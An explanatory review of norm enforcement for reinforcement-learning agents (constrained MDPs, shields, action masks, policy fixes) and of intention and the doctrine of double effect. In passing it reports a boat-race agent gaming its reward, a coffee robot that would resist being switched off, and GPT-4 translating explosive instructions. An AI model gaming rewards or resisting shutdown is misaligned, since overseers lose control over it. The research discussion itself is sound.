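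In a third test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. All of these tests used one small map and one kind of learning algorithm, and they show single routes after training rather than compliance rates over many runs.

### Idling under penalties

Penalties do not always prevent idling. For the pacifist test, the researchers configured the game to make the merchant keep moving toward the market. Neufeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that without this setting, when the only norm is the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out, because every route to the market passes through danger.

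This merchant gives up because it has no lawful way to do its job and the penalty is large, not because it is rewarded for complying. Anyone who regards the ban as a real prohibition should find that result correct, just as Pac-Man had to lose its games under the strictest rules about power pellets. The penalty will seem too high to someone who wrote the ban as one consideration among several.

It is worse if an agent stops working when it could have done the job lawfully. *NormGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to work out a hidden norm, helped by public signals of sanctions. They earned a reward of 10 for each advance toward the goal and lost 20 for breaking the norm and 5 for a collision. Without the two penalties, agents with two neural-network designs completed the task in 100 and 98.3 percent of runs on a familiar layout. Their rates of joint success, which also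 requires keeping the norm, were only 6.7 and 8.7 percent. With the penalties, task success fell to 10.7 and 16.0 percent, while joint success rose only to 8.0 and 12.7 percent.

The experiment did not use restraining bolts. It also changed both penalties at once, so the norm penalty may not account for the whole drop. *NormGym* suggests that frequent waiting may explain the drop. An agent that cannot predict which actions will bring a penalty may do best to wait. A restraining bolt reduces this uncertainty by giving the agent the automaton's state, but only for facts that the automaton registers before the agent acts.

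## The view that prohibitions belong outside the reward

A restraining bolt subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, and to prevent a breach the penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain from one. The courier's penalty of 50 was large enough while the second shop was open, because stealing saved the robot only 8. Suppose the second shop is closed and the delivery is worth 100. After a refusal, taking the box is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and leaving it is worth nothing, so the robot steals. The designer can raise the penalty, but would have to know beforehand the most that the robot could ever gain from a theft.

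Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the prohibition out of the sum of rewards. The agent still maximizes its reward, but only among the options the prohibition allows. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly treated rights as "side constraints" on action rather than goals to promote. A constrained MDP applies the prohibition to whole policies by limiting how often a policy may violate it on average, while a shield applies it to single actions.

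### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to an ordinary MDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. With several norms, each can have its own cost and its own limit.

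If the norm is about histories, the cost must depend on the history too. The extended MDP makes this possible in the same way as for rewards. For "never take after a refusal", the designer can charge a cost of 1 on the step that moves the automaton into its "broken" state and 0 on every other step:

$$c(\langle s, q\rangle, a, \langle s', q'\rangle) = \mathbf{1}[\,q \ne \textit{broken} \text{ and } q' = \textit{broken}\,]$$

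A run incurs this cost at most once, so $J_C(\pi)$ is the probability that the robot breaks the rule during the run. If every theft instead incurs a cost of 1, the constraint limits the expected number of thefts.

Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, which is a poor fit for a prohibition. With a discount factor of 0.9, a theft on step 22 has a discounted cost of $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$, so a robot with a cost limit of 0.1 could steal in every run if it waited until then.

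### What a limit of one in ten allows

Return to the courier with the second shop open and a delivery worth 20, and suppose that the shopkeeper always refuses. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot takes the box anyway. Taking is worth 20 and buying is worth 12, so

$$J_R = 20x + 12(1-x) = 12 + 8x, \qquad J_C = x$$

With a limit of 0.1 violations per delivery, the robot's best policy is to steal the box one time in ten, which earns 12.8 on average, compared with 12 if the limit is 0 and it always buys. An agent that gains from violations will thus commit as many as the limit allows. Over a thousand deliveries, a robot with a limit of 0.1 would steal about a hundred boxes.

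The budget also applies to the whole run, not to each refusal. If the shopkeeper refuses half the time, the robot can steal after one refusal in five and stay within its limit of 0.1. If the shopkeeper refuses one time in ten or less, the robot can steal after every refusal, so the limit gives the most generous shopkeepers no protection.

A limit of this kind is still useful for many purposes, since people often want to keep the rate of accidents or delays below some level. It can also set a minimum probability for an outcome, which Subramani and colleagues showed that a single reward over histories cannot do. But a limit that allows theft one time in ten does not express the view that theft is always forbidden.

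### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let the algorithm find its size. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The agent picks $\pi$ to make this large, while the multiplier $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes it small. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the expression as low as one likes, so such a policy cannot be the solution. For the courier,

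$$\mathcal{L} = 12 + 8x - \lambda(x - d) = 12 + \lambda d + (8 - \lambda)\,x$$

The robot always steals if $\lambda$ is below 8 and never steals if it is above 8. At exactly 8, the value is $12 + 8d$ whatever the robot does, which is 12.8 for a limit $d$ of 0.1 and 12 for a limit of 0. The multiplier of 8 is the rate at which the robot's attainable reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 adds 0.08. No fixed penalty makes the robot steal exactly one time in ten, because even at a penalty of 8 it is indifferent among all its policies.

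The multiplier depends on the circumstances. If the second shop is closed and the delivery is worth 100, any increase in the chance of theft is worth 100 times its size, so the multiplier rises from 8 to 100 while the limit stays the same. A penalty resembles a tax on theft, which fixes the price and lets the number of thefts vary, whereas a limit resembles a quota. With a quota of zero, the multiplier still measures what the robot forgoes, but the robot cannot steal by accepting a penalty of any size.

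A learning algorithm does not know the right multiplier at the start. A common method begins with $\lambda = 0$, trains the agent for a while, and then adjusts:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a limit of 0, the courier's multiplier rises by 0.5 per round and reaches 8 after 16 rounds, and the robot's best policy in each of those rounds is to steal. A constrained MDP defines which policy the agent should end up with. It does not by itself keep the agent from breaking the rule while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real shop.

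### When a limit of zero is infeasible

No policy can meet a limit of zero if every policy carries some chance of a breach. The rule "never take after a refusal" avoids this problem as long as the robot has another action available at every step, because the robot can breach the rule only by choosing to take.

A rule about results, by contrast, may be impossible to guarantee. Suppose the robot must not knock anyone over but is already in a crowd where even the most careful way out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. No limit $d$ below 0.001 is feasible. With such a limit, $J_C(\pi) - d$ stays positive whatever the robot does, so the multiplier in the Lagrangian grows without bound. Eventually the reward hardly matters and the robot simply minimizes the risk. The designer may accept that, but an algorithm that runs until the multiplier settles will not stop by itself. If the designer instead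 raises the limit to 0.001, the problem becomes solvable, but the robot again has a risk budget. If it later finds a gentler way through the crowd, it can use the rest of that budget to hurry.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, aim to make an agent satisfy a temporal-logic specification at every step, both during and after training. Their shield is a program that tracks the history and computes which actions are safe. A *pre-emptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-posed* shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

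The designer supplies two automata, the specification and an abstraction, which is a rough model of how the environment can behave. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can omit whatever is irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything that can really happen. A program combines the two automata into a game whose states $g$ are pairs of automaton states. On each turn the environment produces some label $l$ that the abstraction allows, and the agent answers with an action $a$, which leads to the state $\delta(g, l, a)$. The program treats the environment as an opponent that may produce whichever allowed label is worst for the agent.

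The program then looks for the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The standard method starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which the rule is unbroken, and repeatedly removes those from which the opponent could force the agent out:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g, l, a) \in W_k \,\}$$

Since the number of states is finite, the set eventually stops shrinking. The result is the winning region $W$, and in state $g$ with label $l$ the shield permits the actions

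$$\{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}$$

In the researchers' running example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear. When the valve is open, up to 2 liters can flow in per second while none flows out. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. The program derived this limit, which is not in the rules, from the fact that three seconds of inflow can add 6 liters.

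Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the agent a permitted action, since every state in $W$ has an action that leads back into $W$. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a breach whatever the agent did later.

The courier does not need this foresight, because its theft is itself an action rather than a later result of one, and it can do something else at every step. The winning region therefore contains every state in which the rule is unbroken, and the shield only has to remove "take" from the list of available actions while a refusal stands. In this respect, prohibitions on kinds of action are the easiest rules to enforce with a shield, because they require hardly any model of the world beyond the labels.

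Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the arcade game *Seaquest*. The computation times they report are at most two seconds per shield. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In one grid world, the shielded agent reached the highest score, but an agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not. This fits the complaint about penalties, though the result comes from one grid with one choice of penalty. In *Seaquest*, the shield took its inputs directly from the game's simulator, so it didn't have to recognize anything on the screen.

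A post-posed shield can leave the agent's preferences unchanged. In one version, the agent credits the action it chose with the reward that the shield's replacement earned, so it never learns to avoid unsafe choices. A courier trained this way might reach for the box after every refusal, and the shield would stop it every time. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and note that the shield must then stay on after training. Whether the agent learns to avoid unsafe choices makes no difference to the shopkeeper, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks that a prohibition concerns what an agent chooses.

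### Why "never" is easier than "eventually"

Shields of this kind handle only safety specifications, which are rules where every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. "Never take after a refusal" is one, because once the robot takes the box after a refusal, no later event can make the trace comply.

"Eventually deliver the medicine" is not a safety specification if the robot can go on working indefinitely. The delivery could still come after any number of idle steps, so no single idle step breaks the rule, and a shield that blocks only irreparable breaches would let the robot wait forever. Adding a deadline, as in "Deliver within 30 steps", makes it a safety specification, because a trace with no delivery by step 30 has permanently broken the rule.

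To guarantee on-time delivery, the shield also needs travel times, so that it can forbid detours when time is short. It must assume the worst case, in which the first shopkeeper refuses and the second shop is closed. If the robot must both deliver on time and respect refusals, its starting state is then outside the winning region and no shield exists. A shield always exists for the prohibition alone, so Aquinas's asymmetry between negative and positive precepts also applies to which games an agent can win.

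### Shields that work with probabilities

A worst-case shield can be far too strict where some risk is unavoidable, so probabilistic shields are less strict. As Neufeld and colleagues describe the method, a program uses a simplified MDP to compute the probability of a violation for each state and action, and the shield blocks the actions for which that probability is high.

This needs a richer model than a worst-case shield does, including how other agents in the environment tend to behave. It also brings back the budget. Suppose the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 1 percent, and the agent takes such a risk on each of 100 steps. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

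$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so a low threshold per step can permit a high risk per run. Current research on such shields includes *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which, as its title indicates, has the model learned instead of supplied.

### Action masks

If the forbidden thing is an act, the designer can also write down directly when each action is permissible. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, attach to every action $a$ a formula $\varphi_a$ about the past, and make the action available only when the formula is true. The formulas use the operators "once" and "since". For the courier, one formula is enough:

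$$\varphi_{\textit{takes}} = (\neg\textit{refused} \wedge \neg\textit{takes}) \;\,\mathsf{since}\;\, \textit{allowed}$$

The robot may take a box if someone has given permission and, since then, nobody has refused and the robot has taken nothing. This rule also applies to a robot that never asks, and each permission allows only one box.

A program can keep the formula up to date with a single bit. Write $b_t$ for its truth value at step $t$. Then

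$$b_t = \textit{allowed}_t \,\vee\, (\neg\textit{refused}_t \wedge \neg\textit{takes}_t \wedge b_{t-1})$$

In general, the number of extra yes-or-no features grows linearly with the length of the formulas, so the state space grows at most exponentially, whereas a shield built from a temporal-logic specification can need a doubly exponential number of states. Like a restraining bolt, the mask can use features that the agent does not observe. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent learning under a mask can still find a policy that is optimal among those the mask permits. They also prove that a mask with access to a shield's abstraction and observations can restrict actions in every way the shield can.

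The mask takes less computation than the shield but more work from the designer. The mask for the water tank lets the valve open only if the level is at most 93. The shield's program calculated that limit, but for the mask the designer has to enter it by hand.

Such conditions are easy to get wrong. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, but their printed formulas for the tank appear to violate this assumption if opening and closing are the only actions. A valve that opens at 93 liters can bring the level to 95 one second later. Neither action is then allowed, because the level is too high for "open" and it is too early for "close". A shield avoids such dead ends by construction.

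One experiment compared a mask with a restraining bolt on a version of the party problem in which a robot serves four guests on a 5-by-5 grid. In ten runs of 4,000 training episodes each, the masked robot learned to complete all its deliveries sooner. The robot with the bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations, apparently per run, while the mask makes violations impossible. Some of the difference must be due to exploration, since both robots were set to try random actions 20 percent of the time, and only the mask limits which actions a robot can try.

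Their other test used a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction and loses 1 for each step. Without a mask, the agent learned to shuttle back and forth over one checkpoint and made no progress around the track. With a mask that permitted each direction only after the appropriate checkpoints, it learned to complete laps. The reward was the same in both cases, so the mask made up for a badly designed reward, but it did so by specifying most of the correct behavior.

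### When every action breaks a norm

A worst-case shield keeps the agent out of situations with no lawful action, provided its abstraction of the environment is accurate. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game moves to a "paradise state", which counts as won whatever the agent does. Read literally, the shield then permits every action from that point on. This is mathematically reasonable, because the guarantee covered only environments that match the model, but an engineer would probably want the shield to fall back on something more cautious.

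An agent can also start without a lawful option, or receive a new norm when it is already in trouble. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for norms that appear after training. They leave the trained policy $\pi$ as it is and compute a "policy fix", a changed policy that takes effect from some time $t$. A strict fix chooses

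$$\pi' = \arg\min_{\pi''} \; \max_{\sigma} \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over everything that could happen under $\pi''$, and $p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$ is the penalty for violating norm $\Phi$ in the state at time $t'$. The fix minimizes violations in the worst case and, among tied policies, selects the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. If every policy violates some norm, the formula still selects the least bad one. The alternative, a utility-based fix, maximizes expected reward minus the worst-case penalty.

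Planning for the whole future in this way takes too much computation, so the system plans only $k$ steps ahead and then plans again. It uses answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that fit a list of rules. One part of the program proposes a sequence of actions, and another checks whether any behavior of the environment could make that sequence a violation.

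Adam and Eiter tested this on Pac-Man under the "vegan" norm, in a large maze with four ghosts, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The planner saw only the cells within a given radius of Pac-Man. These are the results for a radius of five:

| Planning | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy fix | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| One step ahead | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
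| Six steps ahead | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

Planning one step ahead, which is essentially what the normative supervisor does, already prevents most violations. Looking further ahead mainly helps Pac-Man stay alive. Average decision time was at most 54 milliseconds in every setting.

In a gardening game with plants and moving frogs on a 100-by-100 grid, the original policy killed 6.8 living things per run. Planning four steps ahead with a radius of three reduced this to 1.74 and took about half a second per move. Planning six steps ahead with a radius of five reduced it only slightly further, to 1.68, and took 6.5 seconds per move.

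The method was also applied to a network router that must not discard high-priority content within 20 time steps. The fix eliminated these violations in four of five simulated scenarios. In the other, they fell only from 95 to 88, because requests for priority content filled the router's memory and made some violations unavoidable.

All of these experiments used the utility-based fix so that the agent would not get stuck when no lawful plan existed. Adam and Eiter set the penalty for killing a plant or frog higher than the reward for any single action. This moves the prohibition out of the reward that the agent learned from and into another sum in the planner, where several gains together could in principle outweigh one violation. The strict fix avoids this by ranking compliance above everything else, though a strict ranking has its own difficulties when every option carries some risk.

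*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended policy fixes to agents that use deep neural networks. Neufeld and colleagues point out that both versions need an abstract model of the environment and cover only maintenance obligations. A policy fix can therefore stop the courier from taking the box while a refusal stands, but it cannot enforce the duty to return a stolen box before the shop closes.

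## The view that intention is not in the history

Reward machines, restraining bolts, shields and policy fixes all evaluate an agent using a record of what it did and what happened around it. Critics object that this record leaves out the agent's plan, which is the deciding fact for some of the gravest prohibitions. They hold that killing an innocent person on purpose is always wrong, but that causing a death as a side effect is sometimes permissible.

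### Self-defense and double effect

In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense* (CCEL edition), Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention", and that what the agent intends determines the moral kind of the act. Someone who strikes an attacker to stay alive therefore does a different kind of act from someone who strikes in order to kill, even if the attacker dies in both cases. Aquinas added that the defender may use no more force than the defense requires. He allowed soldiers and officers of the law, unlike private persons, to intend a death for the public good, but thought that even they sin if private hatred moves them.

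Interpreters disagree about whether Aquinas meant to state a general principle. Later Catholic writers did state one, the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good, or at least indifferent, by its object.
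2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

In traditional Catholic use, the doctrine defines the scope of an absolute ban on causing an innocent person's death for the sake of a good end. It does not excuse every unintended harm. A doctor who relieves the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might not intend the patient's death, but the act still fails the fourth condition. Michael Walzer, who wrote on the ethics of war, argued that agents must also accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the side effects small.

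The Vatican's encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* says that the "object" of an act, in the first condition, can be grasped only from the perspective of the person acting, because it is not "a process or an event of the merely physical order". A labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ normally has only such events as its inputs. Suppose a human courier mishears the shopkeeper's no as a yes and takes the box. The trace contains *refused* and then *takes*, exactly as in a theft, but the courier chose to accept a gift.

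People still cannot describe their acts however they like, because a good further goal does not change an act's object. The encyclical adds that foreseeable consequences can make a wrong act less grave but cannot change its kind. Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, likewise argues against a reading of Aquinas that would let agents redescribe their acts in terms of their good overall aims.

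### Two pilots with the same history

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the stock example its best-known form, with characters called Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the pair to Elizabeth Anscombe's descriptions of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by Jonathan Bennett. If the two pilots attack different places, their histories differ, and a formula about permitted targets could distinguish them.

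Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a harder pair of cases while discussing an objection by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A crowd of civilians is so close to a military target, say a weapons depot, that one bomb will destroy the depot and kill the crowd. The terror pilot drops the bomb to kill the civilians and so demoralize the enemy, and merely foresees that the depot will be destroyed. The strategic pilot drops it to destroy the depot and merely foresees the deaths. Suppose also that both pilots fly the same route and release the same type of bomb at the same moment.

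Whether a pilot is a terror bomber or a strategic bomber depends on the part the deaths play in the plan, not on how the pilot feels about them. Delaney points out that a strategic bomber may welcome the deaths and a terror bomber may regret them.

The critics' argument can now be put as a short proof. Let $h_T$ be the terror pilot's history and $h_S$ the strategic pilot's.

1. Both pilots start in the same state and take the same actions, and the world responds in the same way. So $h_T = h_S$.
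2. A function gives the same output whenever it has the same input. So $f(h_T) = f(h_S)$ for every function $f$ of histories.
3. A function that detected intended killing would need $f(h_T) = 1$ and $f(h_S) = 0$.
4. So no function of histories detects intended killing.

$f$ could be a reward $\bar{R}$, the truth value of an LTLf formula, the state of a reward machine, the cost in a constrained MDP, or the set of actions that a shield permits. A richer logic or a larger memory would not help, because the second step holds for every function.

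The proof is valid, but it assumes that the history describes only the world outside the pilot. If the state also recorded the pilot's plan, the two histories would differ. Nobody can record a human pilot's plan this way. A program's designer can in principle record everything inside the program, but would still have to work out which internal quantities amount to a plan to kill.

### Where the pilots would part ways

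The pilots act alike on this mission, but they would not act alike on every mission. Suppose that each flies only if the mission serves the plan:

| Situation | Terror pilot | Strategic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Depot with civilians beside it | Bombs | Bombs |
| Depot after the civilians have left | Turns back | Bombs |
| Civilians after the army has moved the depot | Bombs | Turns back |

The pilots therefore have different policies, even though they produce the same history on the first mission. The proof does not apply to functions of policies. An examiner who could test both pilots in all three situations in a simulator would have good evidence of what each one intends.

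This matters for rewards too, because a designer usually trains an agent in many situations. If situation $w$ comes up with probability $P(w)$ and policy $\pi$ then produces the history $h_w^{\pi}$, the policy's average score is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_w P(w)\, \bar{R}(h_w^{\pi})$$

A penalty for bombing civilians where there is no depot lowers the terror pilot's average reward and leaves the strategic pilot's unchanged. A reward over histories can therefore favor the strategic pilot in training, even though no reward can single out the terror pilot on the shared mission. Designers can use this when they try to build the distinction into an objective.

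The critics' argument still holds for anyone who can see only a single history, such as a court or an automaton that must give a verdict after each run. It also holds for training that never includes a situation in which the pilots would act differently, for the same reason that no reward can distinguish an honest courier from one that would steal if refused but is never refused.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case from other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the agent starts at the left and the coin is at the far right. An agent trained only on these levels learned to run to the end and ignored coins in other places. Another, trained with coins in many places, learned to go for the coin. On a standard level, both would run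 to the right and finish with the coin. When the coin was directly in front of them instead, only the agent with the varied training stopped heading for the end of the level.

### Goals and causal beliefs

Ward and colleagues use a definition of intention that depends on what an agent wants and what it believes its actions will cause. In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome $o$ by action $a$ if some other action $a'$ would become at least as good for the agent as $a$ if $a'$ were guaranteed to cause $o$ too.

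The definition distinguishes the two pilots. Suppose flying has a utility of −1 for each pilot. The terror pilot values the effect of the deaths at 10 and does not care about the depot. The strategic pilot values the destruction of the depot at 10 and counts the deaths as a loss of 2.

| Course of action | Terror pilot | Strategic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Fly and bomb | 9 | 7 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
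| Stay home, if the civilians would die anyway | 10 | −2 |
| Stay home, if the depot would blow up anyway | 0 | 10 |

If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror pilot would rather stay home, so the terror pilot intends their deaths. The strategic pilot would still rather fly, and so does not intend them. If the depot were going to be destroyed anyway, the strategic pilot would rather stay home and the terror pilot would still rather fly, so only the strategic pilot intends its destruction.

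In one of the paper's examples, a robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumor who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The patient dies. The operation was a cause of the death, but the definition correctly implies that the robot did not intend it. If the chance of survival is 10 percent and the robot's utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, operating has an expected utility of 0.1, while withholding the operation with death guaranteed has an expected utility of only 0. Had the patient survived, the robot would have intended the survival, because withholding the operation with survival guaranteed would have an expected utility of 1.

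The full definition has to cope with chance and with agents that act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues state it for a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of cause and effect with separate variables for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes certain outcomes if they belong to a set of outcomes for which some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

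$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi} \mid W}\Big]$$

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent actually does. The right side is the expected utility if the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the chance settings $W$ the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. The inequality must fail for any smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$.

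The last requirement excludes side effects. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would be enough for her. If all three were guaranteed, keeping the money would be just as good, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend that, because the inequality holds without it. For the surgeon, guaranteeing survival in the 10 percent of settings where the operation works is enough to make withholding it worth 0.1, the same as operating. The guarantee therefore need not cover the settings in which the patient dies.

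The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off beforehand, provided each is a necessary step in its plan. If one of them were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step.

Intention depends on beliefs as much as goals. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

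### Reading intention off behavior

Because an artificial agent's causal beliefs are difficult to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition. An observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then changes its policy. As before, the observer should look for the smallest set of outcomes that, when fixed, changes the policy. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin directly in front of the agent stood in for guaranteeing the outcome.

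They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses a best policy under every possible change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Two such agents that behaved alike under every change would therefore have the same intentions. For these agents, the argument about equal histories does not extend to equal policies.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Some of the changes are strange, such as a world where the civilians die whether or not the pilot flies, and training might never include them. Real systems are also not optimal under every change. Ward and colleagues argue that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in 2023, was close enough to optimal for the test to be informative. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat.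 When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

Another of their tests was less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, and an observer who tests for intention by changing prompts can seldom rule out such side effects.

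### Harms that lie too close to the means

A definition based on plans can also be too narrow. Mark Johnston and David Lewis independently devised a case in which enemy commanders see only the flash of a huge bomb over one of their cities, and the flash makes them surrender. The deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, so the pilot does not intend them under Ward and colleagues' definition. Yet the mission seems much more like terror bombing than like an attack on a depot.

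Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and no solution has won general agreement. Delaney had earlier proposed that an agent intends any foreseen effect that is a strong reason against acting. He gave this up because civilian deaths are always a strong reason against bombing, so every strategic bombing would count as intended killing. Warren Quinn's test is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose. This covers some cases where the harm is of no use to the agent. But Quinn thought that such harm needs only a greater benefit to justify it, so he gave up the exceptionless rule.

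Lawyers often avoid the problem by using the wider notion of indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up an airliner to collect insurance on the plane indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so it does not count these deaths as intended. The bombing would still be wrong under the doctrine of double effect, since an insurance payment is not a proportionate reason for it, but that judgment would rest on weighing one effect against another.

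### Double effect as a program

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed only three that had put double effect into practice. One of these is by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Their program permits an action if it can establish the following from a set $\Gamma$ of background facts and beliefs:

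- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- The total utility of its effects, up to some time horizon, is greater than a fixed positive amount $\gamma$.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action. They left it out of the formal version because it is counterfactual and hard to compute.

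Intention enters through an operator $\mathbf{I}(a, t, \phi)$, which means that agent $a$ intends at time $t$ that $\phi$ be true. For each bad effect $f$ and each later time $y$, the program checks that

$$\Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{I}(a, t, \textit{Holds}(f, y))$$

that is, that nobody can prove from $\Gamma$ that the agent intends $f$. An action can thus pass simply because the designer left an intention out of the facts.

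The program tests whether one effect is a means to another by removing every fact that mentions the things involved in the supposed means. If a stone has broken a window, the breakage no longer follows once the facts about the stone are gone. The destruction of the depot still follows without the facts about the civilians, so their deaths are not a means to it. But the condition applies to every good effect, whether or not the agent was pursuing it. If the deaths would also demoralize the enemy, and the designer counts that as good, the strategic pilot fails the condition along with the terror pilot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect".

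In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that shows what can go wrong when designers fill in such a model. The home could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. It was dark, there was a fire, and people could leave only if they could see. The designers gave the lights a utility of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. They also wrote down by hand which consequences each action was meant to have. For example, an evacuation was meant to get people out of the house.

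The home would not evacuate, because having the lights on had negative utility, which made it a bad effect, and it helped make people safe. The ban on bad means applies no matter how small the bad effect or how great the good. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the plan also breaks another condition, because the designers had listed "lights on" as an intended consequence of the light switch.

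The researchers could not at first agree on a fix, but they now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The use of electricity is then a side effect, and the light that people see by has no negative utility. This changes only how the designers divide up the consequences; the house and the fire are the same. Anscombe's point that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another also applies here.

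In this model, the intention relation pairs types of action with consequences, so "drop the bomb" has the same intended consequences whoever drops it. A designer would need two models to represent both pilots, and would have to know already what each pilot intended. The program applies the doctrine to intentions that someone else has identified.

People may also be biased when they identify intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone might divert a runaway trolley onto a track with one worker, either to save five people or to spare a rare wildflower. Anyone who thinks this person intends the worker's death only in the wildflower case may be basing that judgment on moral disapproval.

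### Learners that do not plan

Many reinforcement-learning agents are model-free. They learn by trial and error which action to take in each state, but do not learn to predict what the action will lead to. After training, they only look up their next action. If intending an outcome requires a causal belief, such agents seem unable to intend anything.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free reinforcement learning agents can act intentionally. They compare these agents to people acting from habit, who often act intentionally without deliberating. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The agent's reward function can stand in for the wanting. Training makes actions that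 tend to produce the rewarded outcome more likely, and this can stand in for the belief and for acting on it. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may be "stretching belief too far".

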